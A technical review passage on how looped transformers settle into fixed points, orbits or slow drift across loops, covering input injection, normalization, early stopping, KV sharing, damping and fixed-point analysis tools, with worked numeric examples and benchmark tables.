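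Blayney and colleagues also measured the change from each loop to the next, and it became small even in Ouro. Shrinking steps can still add up to a large distance. If step t has length 1/t and all steps point the same way, every step from the 65th to the 128th is shorter than 0.016, but they add up to about 0.69, and the total grows without limit as the loop continues. Ouro's outer normalization prevents its state from moving arbitrarily far, but the state can keep drifting.

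### Why each layer gets its own fixed point

A block that settles usually ends in a cyclic fixed point, with a different constant state for each layer. A block with two layers that act on a single number is enough to see this:

B1(h) = h/2 + 3 and B2(h) = h/2.

When the starting number is 0, layer 1 outputs 3 and layer 2 outputs 1.5. On the next loop they output 3.75 and 1.875, then about 3.94 and 1.97. Layer 1's output settles at 4 and layer 2's at 2. From then on, the number still changes within each loop, from 2 to 4 and back to 2, but each layer's output is the same on every loop.

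The general proof is to apply each layer in turn to both sides of the fixed-point equation. It also covers input injection, because the input stays constant from loop to loop and can be treated as part of the first layer. The proof assumes that the whole state repeats, at all token positions, and it doesn't show that a fixed point exists. If one exists and nearby states converge to it, states near the other layers' fixed points converge at the same long-run rate. This is because the Jacobians of the loops that start at different layers are products of the same matrices in rotated order, so they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the example, both loops shrink a small disturbance to a quarter of its size.

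Blayney and colleagues plotted this closed path for the retrofitted Llama on a short greeting, and the last token's state retraced the same cycle with each loop. They also prove that when the states settle, attention must settle too, because a layer's attention pattern changes from one loop to the next by at most a constant times the change in the state. The constant depends on the size of the layer's weights and inputs. In all four models, each layer's attention over the first eight loops was most similar to its own attention in other loops. That includes Ouro, whose attention diverges only at later loops, so similar attention over a few loops doesn't show that a model has a fixed point.

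### How often tokens orbit or slide

Blayney and colleagues also counted the exceptions. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between its state after each loop and its state at loop 128. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When a state circles, it comes close to its final position once per round and then moves away again, so its similarity rises and falls like a wave. Their program sorts the tokens by these rules, and the first rule that fits decides:

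- **Fixed point:** at least 90% of the similarities are 0.95 or higher.
- **Orbit:** after the program removes any overall trend, the strongest wave swings by at least 0.05 from trough to peak and completes at least two cycles.
- **Slider:** the similarity rises by more than 0.05 along its trend line over the whole series.
- **Unknown:** none of the above.

To test for an orbit, the program first fits a straight line to the series and subtracts it (detrending), so that a steady rise doesn't count as part of a wave. It then fades out both ends of the series, because abrupt ends create false frequencies. It uses a Fourier transform to split the result into waves of different frequencies and picks the strongest one.

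Orbits and sliders were very rare when Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn on all tokens in the GSM8K test set with different system prompts (instructions that come before the question).

| System prompt | Tokens without a fixed point | Tokens in an orbit | Questions with at least one token without a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long persona | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Padding tokens, same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |
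| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Short maths instruction | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |

The test set has 1,319 questions, so the exceptions occurred in about 10 of them without a system prompt and in about 37 with the long persona. In the retrofitted Llama, the program found an orbit in only one question.

The long persona describes Huginn as a thoughtful assistant that reasons step by step. Geiping and colleagues used the same prompt for their plots of orbits, which may partly explain why they saw so many. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because the same number of padding tokens produced far fewer orbits.

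Blayney and colleagues warn that the percentages depend strongly on the thresholds, which they chose by hand after looking at the trajectories. The exceptions remained rare with other settings, though, and the long persona still produced the most of them.

The threshold for a fixed point is loose. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so a state that circles within 18° of its final position counts as settled. If the state's length stays constant, it can be almost a third of that length away from its final position. The 0.02% figure therefore covers only tokens with large, lasting movements, and more tokens may be on small orbits. The rare exceptions may still matter, because a single number in a maths problem can decide the answer.

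The program also labelled some tokens as orbiting at one layer and settled at another. This is consistent with the proof above, because the proof concerns the whole state and the program labels each token separately. A token that has settled at one layer can move at the next because it attends to another token that is still moving. The same movement can also exceed 18° at one layer and stay below 18° at another.

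### When each token settles

A model can have a fixed point for almost every token, but the number of loops needed to reach it can vary widely between tokens. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) measured this in a small model with Huginn's layout and 57 million parameters, trained on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web text with 8 loops on average. After each loop, Logan had the model predict the next token and calculated the KL divergence between that prediction and the one from the previous loop. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Logan counted a token as moving while its divergence was above 0.001.

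| Loop | Mean divergence from previous loop | Mean change of state | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 1.52 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.000033 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.030 | 0.1% |

Logan writes that the median token converges by loop 6, but according to these figures, most tokens are still moving at loop 6 and the median token stops between loops 6 and 7.

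The state slows down along with the predictions, although it could have kept moving in directions that don't affect them. Up to loop 8, each step is on average about 0.58 times as long as the one before, much like the one-number loop with a = 0.6. Between loops 12 and 16 the factor is about 0.68, perhaps because the directions that shrink quickly have died out by then and the slower ones remain. If the factor stays there, the steps after loop 16 add up to only about 0.06. This suggests that the state approaches a limit, unlike steps of length 1/t, whose sum grows without bound. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one small model.

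*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between tokens in Huginn. The second part of the work, "Rethinking at Fixed Points", counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. A token's position was only weakly correlated with the number of loops it needed (a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 would mean that tokens converged in exactly the order they appear in the text).

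A later token can settle before an earlier one. In these models each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so movement can pass only from earlier tokens to later ones. A later token that attends to a moving token can't be exactly at rest, but its own changes can stay below 2% if it gives that token little attention. Huang and colleagues count such nearly stationary states as fixed points, so their results also include slow points.

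How quickly predictions stabilize also depends on the type of token. Under a rule that stopped each token once its prediction stabilized, spaces in Logan's model took 3.58 loops on average, numerals 3.81, punctuation 4.16 and words 4.25. In a still smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals took the longest. Logan suggests that this is because the stories contain recurring simple arithmetic, while numerals on the web are often isolated and more loops don't help to predict them.

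### Movement within and between blocks

The models described so far have only one looped block. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model, roughly the size of GPT-2, with three looped blocks. Layer 4 loops by itself, then layers 5 and 6 loop as a pair, then layer 7 loops by itself. All other layers run once.

Within each block, the steps shrank quickly, usually within 5 to 10 loops. Pappone and colleagues also measured the angle between consecutive steps. Late in training, its cosine levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.65, which means each step turned roughly 50° to 60° from the one before. Orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0, though the paper describes the steps as increasingly orthogonal. Steps that shrink and keep turning form a spiral, as a complex pair of eigenvalues with a magnitude below 1 would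 produce. At these angles, the spiral completes a turn in six or seven loops. The measurements are averages over tokens, so many tokens may follow other paths.

The state moved much further between one block and the next than in a typical step inside a loop. Pappone and colleagues call this larger movement drift, but it isn't drift as the term is used here, because the state passes to a block with different weights and would probably move even if the previous loop had settled completely.

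Their measure of the contrast divides the distance between blocks by the average step within the loop. This ratio depends on the number of loops, because each extra loop adds a small step and lowers the average. For example, if the steps in a loop are 8, 4, 2 and 1, their average is 3.75, and a jump of 10 to the next block gives a ratio of 2.7. After four more loops, each halving the step, the average is about 2 and the ratio about 5, although the jump is the same. The result still supports the idea that the state changes little once a loop has run for a while and changes a lot when new weights take over. But Blayney and colleagues found that inside longer blocks the state can travel a long way from layer to layer and come back, and the average step from one loop to the next doesn't include this movement.

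### Stopping each token early

If most tokens settle before the last loop, a model could save computation by stopping them early. Geiping and colleagues tried this on Huginn without extra training, stopping the loop for a token when the KL divergence between two consecutive predictions fell below 0.0005. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation, early stopping lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56. Starting each new token from the previous token's final state, instead of random numbers, saved another one or two loops.

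Logan compared an early-exit rule of this kind with running the same number of loops for every token. With 8 loops for every token, the model's loss was 3.189. Logan reports that the rule reached this quality with 4.94 loops on average, a reduction of 38%. The match is close but not exact, because the detailed results show a loss of 3.192 at an average of 5 loops. Most of this reduction is also possible without a rule for individual tokens, since running 5 loops for every token gave a loss of 3.199. The rule helped more at an average of 3 loops, where the loss was 3.231, compared with 3.272 when every token had 3.

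Logan also trained a small predictor to judge from a token's current state whether its prediction would still change. It performed worse than the simple rule, needing an average of 7.99 loops to match the quality of 8. Logan attributes this to the fact that the rule checks whether the prediction has changed, whereas the predictor uses only a single state.

Stopping tokens early did not make Logan's model faster, because the test program still ran every loop and discarded the results for stopped tokens. Logan estimates that a system that could group the remaining tokens perfectly would run about 1.5 times as fast.

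Pappone and colleagues propose a different signal, the length of the difference between two consecutive steps, which they call acceleration. The model stops looping on a token when this falls below a threshold twice in a row. In their tests, loosening the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 reduced the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. A rule based on KL divergence was slower because it computes a full prediction after every loop. A rule based on step size lost quality at loose thresholds.

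They argue that step size is misleading on a spiral, where the state keeps turning at a steady speed, and that acceleration drops once the curve becomes regular. But on a steady spiral that turns 60° at each step, acceleration stays as high as step size, because the difference between two equal steps 60° apart is as long as each step. If the steps also shrink, acceleration is larger than the latest step. At the same threshold, the acceleration rule therefore stops later, and having to pass the test twice delays it further. Stopping later may account for much of its quality advantage over the step-size rule.

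### What a model can skip after settling

Near a fixed point, the end state matters more than the path to it. Huang and colleagues use this to reduce computation in training and text generation.

Looped models can use less memory when tokens settle. For every token, a layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which carries the information they receive from it. The model keeps these in memory while it generates text. In a looped model, each loop produces its own keys and values, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Once a token has settled, successive loops produce almost the same keys and values, so the model can keep only those from the last loop. Huang and colleagues call this terminal KV sharing. Their models have one layer before the loop, two inside it and one after it, so with five loops, sharing reduces the stored sets from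 12 to 4.

Sharing is also a practical test of whether the states have settled. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results in which sharing barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but caused Ouro's to collapse, even at its usual four loops. They saw the same contrast in their own 1.6-billion-parameter models. With sharing, a model always trained with five loops and full backpropagation fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on GSM8K. For models trained with varying numbers of loops, drawn from a distribution that training adjusts, sharing changed the average score on a set of other tests by at most 0.4 points.

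They also prove that sharing doesn't change the state a token eventually reaches if the earlier tokens converge and the token's own loop is a contraction. Normally, a token's third loop reads what earlier tokens produced in their third loop, whereas with sharing every loop reads their final keys and values. This may change the early loops, but the contraction gradually removes the difference.

Looped models can be trained by backpropagating through just the last few loops. Near a fixed point, this gives the first terms of the infinite sum that a deep equilibrium model computes in full. With a = 0.5, two loops give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and four give 1.875, while the full sum is 2. Unlike the equilibrium formula, the shortened calculation also makes sense early in training, when the states haven't settled. It also seems to encourage settling. In models always trained with five loops, running 64 loops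 raised perplexity by more than 25% if training had backpropagated through all five, but by at most 2% if it had backpropagated through only the last two.

Reinforcement learning can also reuse final states. The model writes several answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Normally, the loops run again to compute the gradient. Huang and colleagues instead saved the final states while the model was writing and approximated the gradient from them, which cut the time for this part of the update from 2.77 to 1.39 seconds. The model's GSM8K score rose from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.2% for full backpropagation. Writing the answers still took most of the training time.

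Skipping the loops altogether reduces accuracy more. Huang and colleagues trained a small "student" network to predict the final state of a prompt directly, and the original model then wrote the answer as usual. The largest model read long prompts 1.79 times as fast this way, but its score on GSM8K fell from 47.9% to 32.9%. Running two loops on the prompt instead of five took almost the same time as using the student and scored 33.1%. On other tests the student did slightly better than two loops. The average gap between the student and the full model also grew with model size, from 1.0 to 4.5 points. Later computations can use a known final state without the intermediate states, but so far the student can't produce that final state as reliably as the loops do.

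### Running more loops than in training

Ouro's developers found that it performs worse when it runs for more than its usual four loops, in results cited by Blayney and colleagues. Its layers also change what they do from one loop to the next, so at high loop counts the processing no longer resembles what the model learned in training. Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, performs as well or better when it runs for more.

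The number of loops that help Huginn depends on the task, and seems to grow with the amount of context in the prompt. Huginn solves almost none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and up to 42% with 32. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, about 20 loops with one worked example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

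Extra loops barely changed the loss of Logan's model, which was 3.202 at 8 loops and 3.203 at both 16 and 32. This is expected if the states have already settled and further loops leave them almost unchanged. Huginn and Logan's model were both trained with varying numbers of loops. A smaller model that Logan always trained with 4 loops behaved more like Ouro, and its loss rose from 1.97 at 4 loops to 2.50 at 16.

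Logan suggests that a looped model improves with additional loops only up to the average number used in training. Of two small models, the one trained with an average of 4 loops stopped improving at 4, and the larger one, trained with an average of 8, stopped at 8. Huginn's results are roughly compatible with this, although Logan reads them as showing that loops beyond 32 are also useful. The two small models differ in size and training text, so a proper test would vary only the average number of loops.

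## Which design choices make a loop settle?

A looped network that has found the right answer can lose it if the loop keeps running, a failure known as overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) studied this in looped convolutional networks. According to Labovich, these networks avoided overthinking only if every loop received the input again, and this input injection helped far more than making a network without it deeper or wider. The paper also introduced a "progressive" loss, which runs the loop a random number of times before the part that training learns from. This makes it harder for a network to tie a step of its solution to a particular loop.

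Labovich tries to explain why injection is necessary. The standard of success is a correct fixed point, because a model that has reached one can keep looping without losing its answer. (An orbit would do just as well if every state on it decoded to the same answer.)

### Why setting the starting state isn't enough

Suppose the input only sets the starting state, and the loop is h ← f(h). A fixed point is then a solution of f(h) = h. For a state of n numbers, this is a system of n equations in n unknowns, whose solutions are normally isolated, just as two curves in a plane normally cross at separate points. Two curves can also coincide along a stretch, but even a slight change to either one usually separates them.

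The one-number loop h ← a·h + b behaves the same way. With a = 1 and b = 0, every number is a fixed point, so the loop preserves its starting value. If a changes to 0.999, only the fixed point at 0 remains. If b changes to 0.001 instead, there is no fixed point.

To prove this for larger states, Labovich assumes transversality: at every fixed point, small changes to the state and the weights together can move g in every direction. In the one-number loop, changing b moves g directly, so the assumption always holds. The proof then takes four steps:

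1. By the transversality theorem, a result from differential topology, changes to the state alone can move g in every direction at each fixed point. This holds for almost all weights, which means all except a set of volume zero (the line a = 1 in the example).
2. The derivatives of g with respect to the state form the matrix J − I, where J is the Jacobian of the loop. By step 1 this matrix is invertible, so J has no eigenvalue of exactly 1.
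3. By the inverse function theorem, g takes each value only once in a small region around a fixed point. There can't be a second fixed point in that region.
4. Isolated points are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If outer normalization keeps the state within a bounded region, there are only finitely many.

The input can therefore affect only which of these fixed points the state reaches. In the loop h ← tanh(2h), a positive starting number leads to 0.96 and a negative one leads to −0.96, regardless of its size.

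This is less restrictive than it sounds. A loop that applies tanh(2h) to each of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ attracting fixed points, and a puzzle such as sudoku has only finitely many answers. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinitely many loops. With a = 0.9999 and b = 0, the one-number loop has a single fixed point, but the state keeps 99% of its starting value after 100 loops.

It is also uncertain whether transformers satisfy the assumption. Labovich proves it for a linear network with linearly independent token vectors, which requires at least as many numbers per token as there are tokens, and offers this as a heuristic for transformers. The paper's own prefix-sum test doesn't meet that requirement, since it has 512 tokens with 256 numbers each. Labovich also extends the theorem to states that keep moving while the model's output stays constant, assuming transversality for the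 output. The paper's example is a final normalization that ignores a vector's length, but this can't satisfy the assumption because its outputs all have the same length, so no small change can move them lengthwise.

The second argument, about training, seems more serious. The derivative of the state after T loops with respect to the starting state is a product of T Jacobians. If the state converges to a fixed point whose spectral radius is below 1, this product shrinks exponentially. For h ← 0.5·h, the product is 0.5ᵀ, which is about one billionth after 30 loops. The layers that compute the starting state from the input would then receive almost no training signal. With a radius of 1 or more, the signal need not fade, but the loop converges very slowly or practically never.

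### How injection keeps the input in the state

With injection, the loop becomes h ← f(h, x). The effect of the starting state still fades, but the input x enters again at every step. In h ← 0.5·h + e, the latest injection contributes e to the state, the one before it 0.5e, the one before that 0.25e, and so on. These contributions add up to 2e, the fixed point.

For the general case, Labovich proves that if the state converges to a fixed point with a spectral radius below 1, the effect of the input on the state approaches

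dh*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x.

Deep equilibrium models use the same formula for their gradients, with a weight in place of x. The result is usually not zero, so the fixed point moves smoothly as the input changes. Small changes to the starting state don't change which fixed point the loop reaches.

The proof assumes a spectral radius below 1, and whether a model has one depends partly on where the input enters. Most models replace the state with a mixture of state and input, W·h + V·x, before the first layer. Labovich calls this external recall. The alternative is internal recall, where the state stays on the residual stream and the model uses the mixture only to compute the update.

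For a state of one number, let p be the derivative of the mixture with respect to the state, and q the derivative of the layer's update with respect to the mixture. Each loop multiplies a small disturbance by p·(1 + q) with external recall and by 1 + p·q with internal recall. If p is 0.5 and the layer does almost nothing yet (q ≈ 0), these factors are about 0.5 and 1. The external loop is already stable because it roughly halves disturbances, while the internal loop barely changes their size and needs the layer to learn an update that opposes them. In sudoku models without outer normalization, Labovich found that external recall converged on 16 of 20 test inputs and internal recall on none.

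Outer normalization can help a loop settle by shrinking small disturbances. If the residual sum is ten times the standard size, rescaling divides both the sum and any small disturbance by ten. It also removes the part of a disturbance that only changes the vector's length. In the sudoku models with outer normalization, the spectral radius at the fixed points was between 0.89 and 0.96. When Labovich left the normalization out of the calculation at the same states, the radius rose to between 4 and 2,130.

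However, a model trained without outer normalization can still learn to converge. With external recall, such models had spectral radii of 0.93 to 0.97 and converged slightly more often than the normalized ones (on 16 of 20 inputs, against 14). Outer normalization clearly helped only with internal recall, where it raised the count from 0 to 10 of 20. Convergence didn't guarantee correct answers. At the highest learning rate tested, the unnormalized models with external recall converged on 8 of 10 inputs but solved none of the hard sudokus.

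Tokens became less alike as Labovich's sudoku models with outer normalization approached the fixed point. In the single-layer models, the cosine similarity between tokens fell by more than half. Outer normalization therefore didn't stabilize these loops by making all tokens alike, which would have been less useful.

### Chess, sudoku and prefix sums

Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers with about a million parameters on easy chess, sudoku and prefix-sum problems, using at most 30 loops, then ran them for 500 loops on hard ones. In the chess task, the model finds the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess, rated below 1600 in training and from 1600 to 2000 in the hard test. The hard sudokus are those that force a standard solver to backtrack most often. In the prefix-sum task, the model determines at each position in a string of zeros and ones whether the number of ones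 so far is odd or even. The strings have 32 digits in training and 512 in the hard test. Attention reaches only a few neighbouring digits in this task, so information needs around a hundred loops or more to cross a long string.

The table gives the percentage of problems answered completely correctly, first for easy problems and then for hard ones. Each figure is the average of ten training runs at the best setting tried for that difficulty, so the two figures in a cell can come from different settings.

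| Design | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and outer normalization | 78.3 / 41.3 | 57.8 / 34.7 | 100 / 99.9 |
| Injection only | 72.7 / 36.8 | 52.2 / 21.3 | 100 / 95.6 |
| No injection | 43.9 / 17.2 | 37.5 / 8.5 | 95.0 / 0.0 |
| 15 different layers, no loop | 78.0 / 40.5 | 3.9 / 0.2 | 60.3 / not compared |

Injection made a large difference on all three tasks. Without it, the best model solved 95% of the short prefix sums and none of the long ones. Labovich explains that a longer string adds numbers to the state, which changes the set of fixed points, so a model that has learned to choose among the old ones can't reuse what it learned. Chess boards and sudoku grids stay the same size, and there the models without injection kept some of their accuracy. Injection adds only 0.13 million parameters, while the 15-layer models have at least 11.9 million and fail at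 sudoku, so extra parameters don't explain its benefit.

The evidence for outer normalization is weaker than it looks in the table. On chess, the 4.5-point gain comes from models that use a GRU, a learned gate that blends the old state with the update. These models also have 1.39 million parameters instead of 0.98 million. With ordinary rescaling, the best score on hard chess puzzles was 37.0%, about the same as the 36.8% without outer normalization. On hard sudokus, outer normalization helped only models with internal recall. Adding rescaling to models with the usual external recall lowered the best score from 21.3% to 16.8%.

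Outer normalization seems to make training less sensitive to the learning rate. At the highest rate used for chess, models with external recall scored 0% on hard puzzles when they normalized only the inputs of attention and the MLP, 37.0% with outer rescaling, and 41.3% with a GRU. Labovich found that high learning rates increase the spectral radius of W, the matrix that carries the old state into the mixture. Without outer normalization, no model with external recall and a radius above 1.1 solved any hard problem.

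### Shrinking the old state

Injection often changes two things, because the matrix that mixes in the input can also shrink the old state. The linear account of a loop, h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e), separates these effects, with A acting on the old state and B on the input. Blayney and colleagues use it to compare pre-norm loops with and without injection. Without injection, the residual stream carries the old state forward unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix multiplies the concatenated old state and input, and the half that acts on the old state is A.

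This half usually starts with a spectral radius below 1. If its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ and each token is represented by D numbers, the radius approaches σ·√D as D grows. Xavier initialization, a common way to choose starting weights, makes this about 0.82 for a matrix of this shape. Training could increase the radius, but Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 (Llama), 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2) in three retrofitted models. They also report 0.24 for Huginn, but note that the linear account doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro because both normalize the residual stream itself.

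Even where the account holds, A is only part of the loop, so a small spectral radius of A makes settling more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In a loop whose state is a single number, with A = 0.5, a nonlinear part with a slope of 0.8 makes the total slope 1.3, and disturbances grow. With A = 1 and a slope of −0.5 in the nonlinear part, the total is 0.5 and disturbances die out.

To rule out effects of training, Blayney and colleagues also ran 12-layer looped models with random weights. They tried the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without injection, and averaged the results over five sets of weights. No design was stable without injection, and most were stable with it.

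Ouro's scheme, which includes outer normalization, was the exception and stayed unstable even with injection, so the two together do not always make a loop stable, at least before training. In a further test with 16 layers, some pre-norm models with injection oscillated.

The pre-norm models without injection were unstable but seemed to converge, because the cosine similarity between the current state and the final state was high even as the state kept growing. Suppose a state starts at (0, 1) and each loop adds (1, 0). After 10 loops it is at (10, 1), and after 128 loops at (128, 1). The cosine similarity between these two states is 0.996, although they are 118 apart and the steps never get shorter. If the model normalizes the state before predicting a word, its predictions may still settle, because normalization removes the growing length. The retrofitted Llama's tokens were also classified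 by cosine similarity, but in that model the distance to the final state shrank as well.

Blayney and colleagues then tested the effect of A directly by replacing it with a single number ρ in the 140M version of Parcae, so each loop multiplies the old state by ρ before adding everything else. They trained models with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and one with Parcae's usual learned A. In training, the number of loops averaged 8 and never exceeded 16.

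With ρ = 1, the state kept growing in longer runs, and perplexity rose when the number of loops exceeded the training range. The attention patterns also drifted from those at loop 16. The model with ρ = 0.25 kept its attention patterns through 128 loops, and the stable models' perplexity stayed consistent.

Since all five models inject the input, injection alone can't explain the difference. When ρ is 1, every loop adds B·e to a state that hasn't decayed, much like the one-number loop h ← h + 1. The nonlinear part could have learned to cancel this growth, but it didn't. The experiment covers only one small model and doesn't show how close to 1 ρ can get before this growth becomes a problem.

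To keep the state from exploding, Prairie and colleagues build the shrinkage into Parcae's design by constraining A to have a spectral radius below 1. Since A is diagonal, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each number in a token's vector has its own learned factor, so keeping every factor between −1 and 1 is enough. The factors can still differ widely. Over eight loops, a factor of 0.9 preserves 43% of the old value, while a factor of 0.25 preserves almost nothing.

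Prairie and colleagues report that Parcae outperforms earlier looped models with the same data and number of parameters, and that it matches the quality of ordinary transformers up to twice its size. Additional loops at test time help less and less, with quality levelling off exponentially. This could happen if each loop shrinks the state's distance to a fixed point by a constant factor, but the quality curve alone doesn't show that the state has settled.

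### Residual scaling instead of outer normalization

Outer normalization has a cost. In very deep ordinary transformers, normalizing the residual stream makes training unstable, and a looped transformer is in effect a very deep one. Pre-norm models train better at great depth, but their states can grow without bound. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, combine pre-norm with scaling factors that limit this growth. Inside the block, each attention or MLP step becomes

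z ← α₁·z + β₁·f(Norm(z)),

and between loops the model mixes in the input x:

z ← α₂·z + β₂·x.

Both α₁ and α₂ lie between 0 and 1. A block with L layers has 2L steps, so one loop multiplies the old state by a = α₂·α₁²ᴸ. Movahedi and colleagues set β₂ to 1 − a and choose β₁ to match. If c is the largest output of a step, each loop adds at most (1 − a)·(‖x‖ + α₂·c) to the size of the state. Dividing this bound by 1 − a, as for the fixed point of the one-number loop, shows that the size of a settled state is at most ‖x‖ + α₂·c.

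A bounded state is guaranteed to settle only if α₂ is small enough to make the whole loop a contraction. Movahedi and colleagues start with a small α₂ but let training change it, because too strong a contraction limits what the model can compute. For some inputs, the state then oscillates around a fixed point.

### Damping an oscillation

The remedy is damped iteration, which can also find the fixed points of some deep equilibrium models:

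g(z) = (1 − η)·z + η·f(z), with η between 0 and 1.

The damped loop g(z) = (1 − η)z + ηf(z) has the same fixed points as f, because g(z) = z exactly when f(z) = z. Damping changes each eigenvalue λ of f's Jacobian at a fixed point to 1 − η + ηλ. If λ = −1.2, the undamped loop turns a disturbance of 1 into −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, so the state moves further from the fixed point on each loop. With η = 0.5, the eigenvalue becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the disturbance shrinks from 1 to −0.1 to 0.01.

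Damping can also make an outward spiral settle. With η = 0.5, the eigenvalues 0.5 ± i, whose magnitude is about 1.12, become 0.75 ± 0.5i, whose magnitude is about 0.90. But damping can't help with λ = 1.2, which becomes 1 + 0.2η and stays above 1 for every positive η. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η makes a fixed point attractive if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

Damping slows down directions that would have converged anyway. With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.95, and convergence in that direction takes about twice as many loops. The FPRM model therefore reduces η only after several loops without progress. It measures progress by the residual, which is the largest difference between z and f(z) relative to the largest entry of f(z). This is a better measure than the size of the damped step, which shrinks when η is reduced even if the state is no closer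 to a fixed point.

The residual also determines when the loop stops. In the experiments on stopping, the threshold was 0.1, which allows a change of up to 10% per undamped loop, so some of the states where the loop stopped may be slow points. During training, the loop also stops if η becomes very small, even if the state hasn't settled. Damping can make a repelling fixed point attractive, so FPRM's undamped loop might not settle even though FPRM does.

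### What Fixed-Point Reasoners achieved

Movahedi and colleagues compared FPRM with TRM, the small puzzle-solving model with nested loops, and with the Attractor Model on four benchmarks. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks are grid puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | 7M | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
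| TRM, original report | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM, reproduced | 7M | 72.6% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 6.2% |
| Attractor Model, original report | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% | – | – |
| Attractor Model, reproduced | 27M | 71.4% | – | – | – |

FPRM has its clearest advantage on sudoku, and it doesn't need nested loops. The Attractor Model's published maze score is higher than FPRM's, but Movahedi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Attractor Model's published results. Their sudoku score was 20 points lower than the one Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported, which casts some doubt on the original figures.

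FPRM also adjusts its computation to the length of a problem. One task is to track the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. In the A5 version, which allows only rearrangements made of an even number of swaps, FPRM trained on lists of 32 and then solved 98.1% of lists of 128. TRM solved 45.8%, or 91.4% with an added short convolution that helps each position use its neighbours. When TRM used both the convolution and its learned halting rule, accuracy fell to 65.3%. FPRM's halting rule doesn't save time yet, because the program keeps finished problems in the batch until the last one stops.

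These comparisons with TRM change several things at once. To isolate the effect of normalization, Movahedi and colleagues trained another version of FPRM that normalizes the residual stream instead of scaling it. On sudoku, the version with residual scaling kept gaining accuracy for almost twice as many loops before levelling off. The typical residual was similar in size in both versions and fell below the stopping threshold, so the difference in accuracy can't come simply from one version settling and the other not.

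## Can the fixed-point tools made for recurrent networks be used on looped transformers?

Knowing that a loop settles doesn't explain what it computes, but researchers have a standard way to work this out for older recurrent networks. They look for states that the network's update would leave unchanged, approximate the network near each one with a matrix, and use the matrix to work out what information the network keeps and loses. David Sussillo and Omri Barak described the method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). In 2018, Matthew Golub and Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a TensorFlow toolbox that automates the search.

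### Searching for states that stand still

The method measures how far one step of the network moves a state h:

q(h) = ½‖h − F(h)‖².

This number, q, is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. The search starts from a state the network visited during its task and lowers q by gradient descent on the state, leaving the weights unchanged. Researchers repeat this from many states because a network can have many fixed points, and they choose visited states because fixed points far from any of these probably don't affect the network's behaviour.

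The gradient of q is (I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h)), where J is the Jacobian at h. Backpropagation through a single step computes it without writing J out. The gradient is zero at every fixed point, because h − F(h) is zero there. Elsewhere it can be zero only if I − J has no inverse, which means J has an eigenvalue of 1. So the search can also end at a slow point. In the earlier example h ← h + h² + 0.001, which has no fixed point, q is lowest at h = 0, where the map's derivative is 1 and q is 0.0000005.

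Unlike a plain loop, the search can also find fixed points that repel nearby states. Under h ← 2h + 1, looping from 0 gives 1, 3 and 7, which moves away from the fixed point at −1. Gradient descent on q = ½(h + 1)² with a step size of 0.5 moves towards it, from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. Repelling points can be informative, as in h ← tanh(2h), where the one at 0 separates the starting values that lead to 0.96 from those that lead to −0.96. The solver in a deep equilibrium model can find repelling points too, but it looks for only one solution per input and does not use slow points.

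### Sentiment networks add up evidence along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM (a network with gates that control what it keeps) trained on Yelp reviews.

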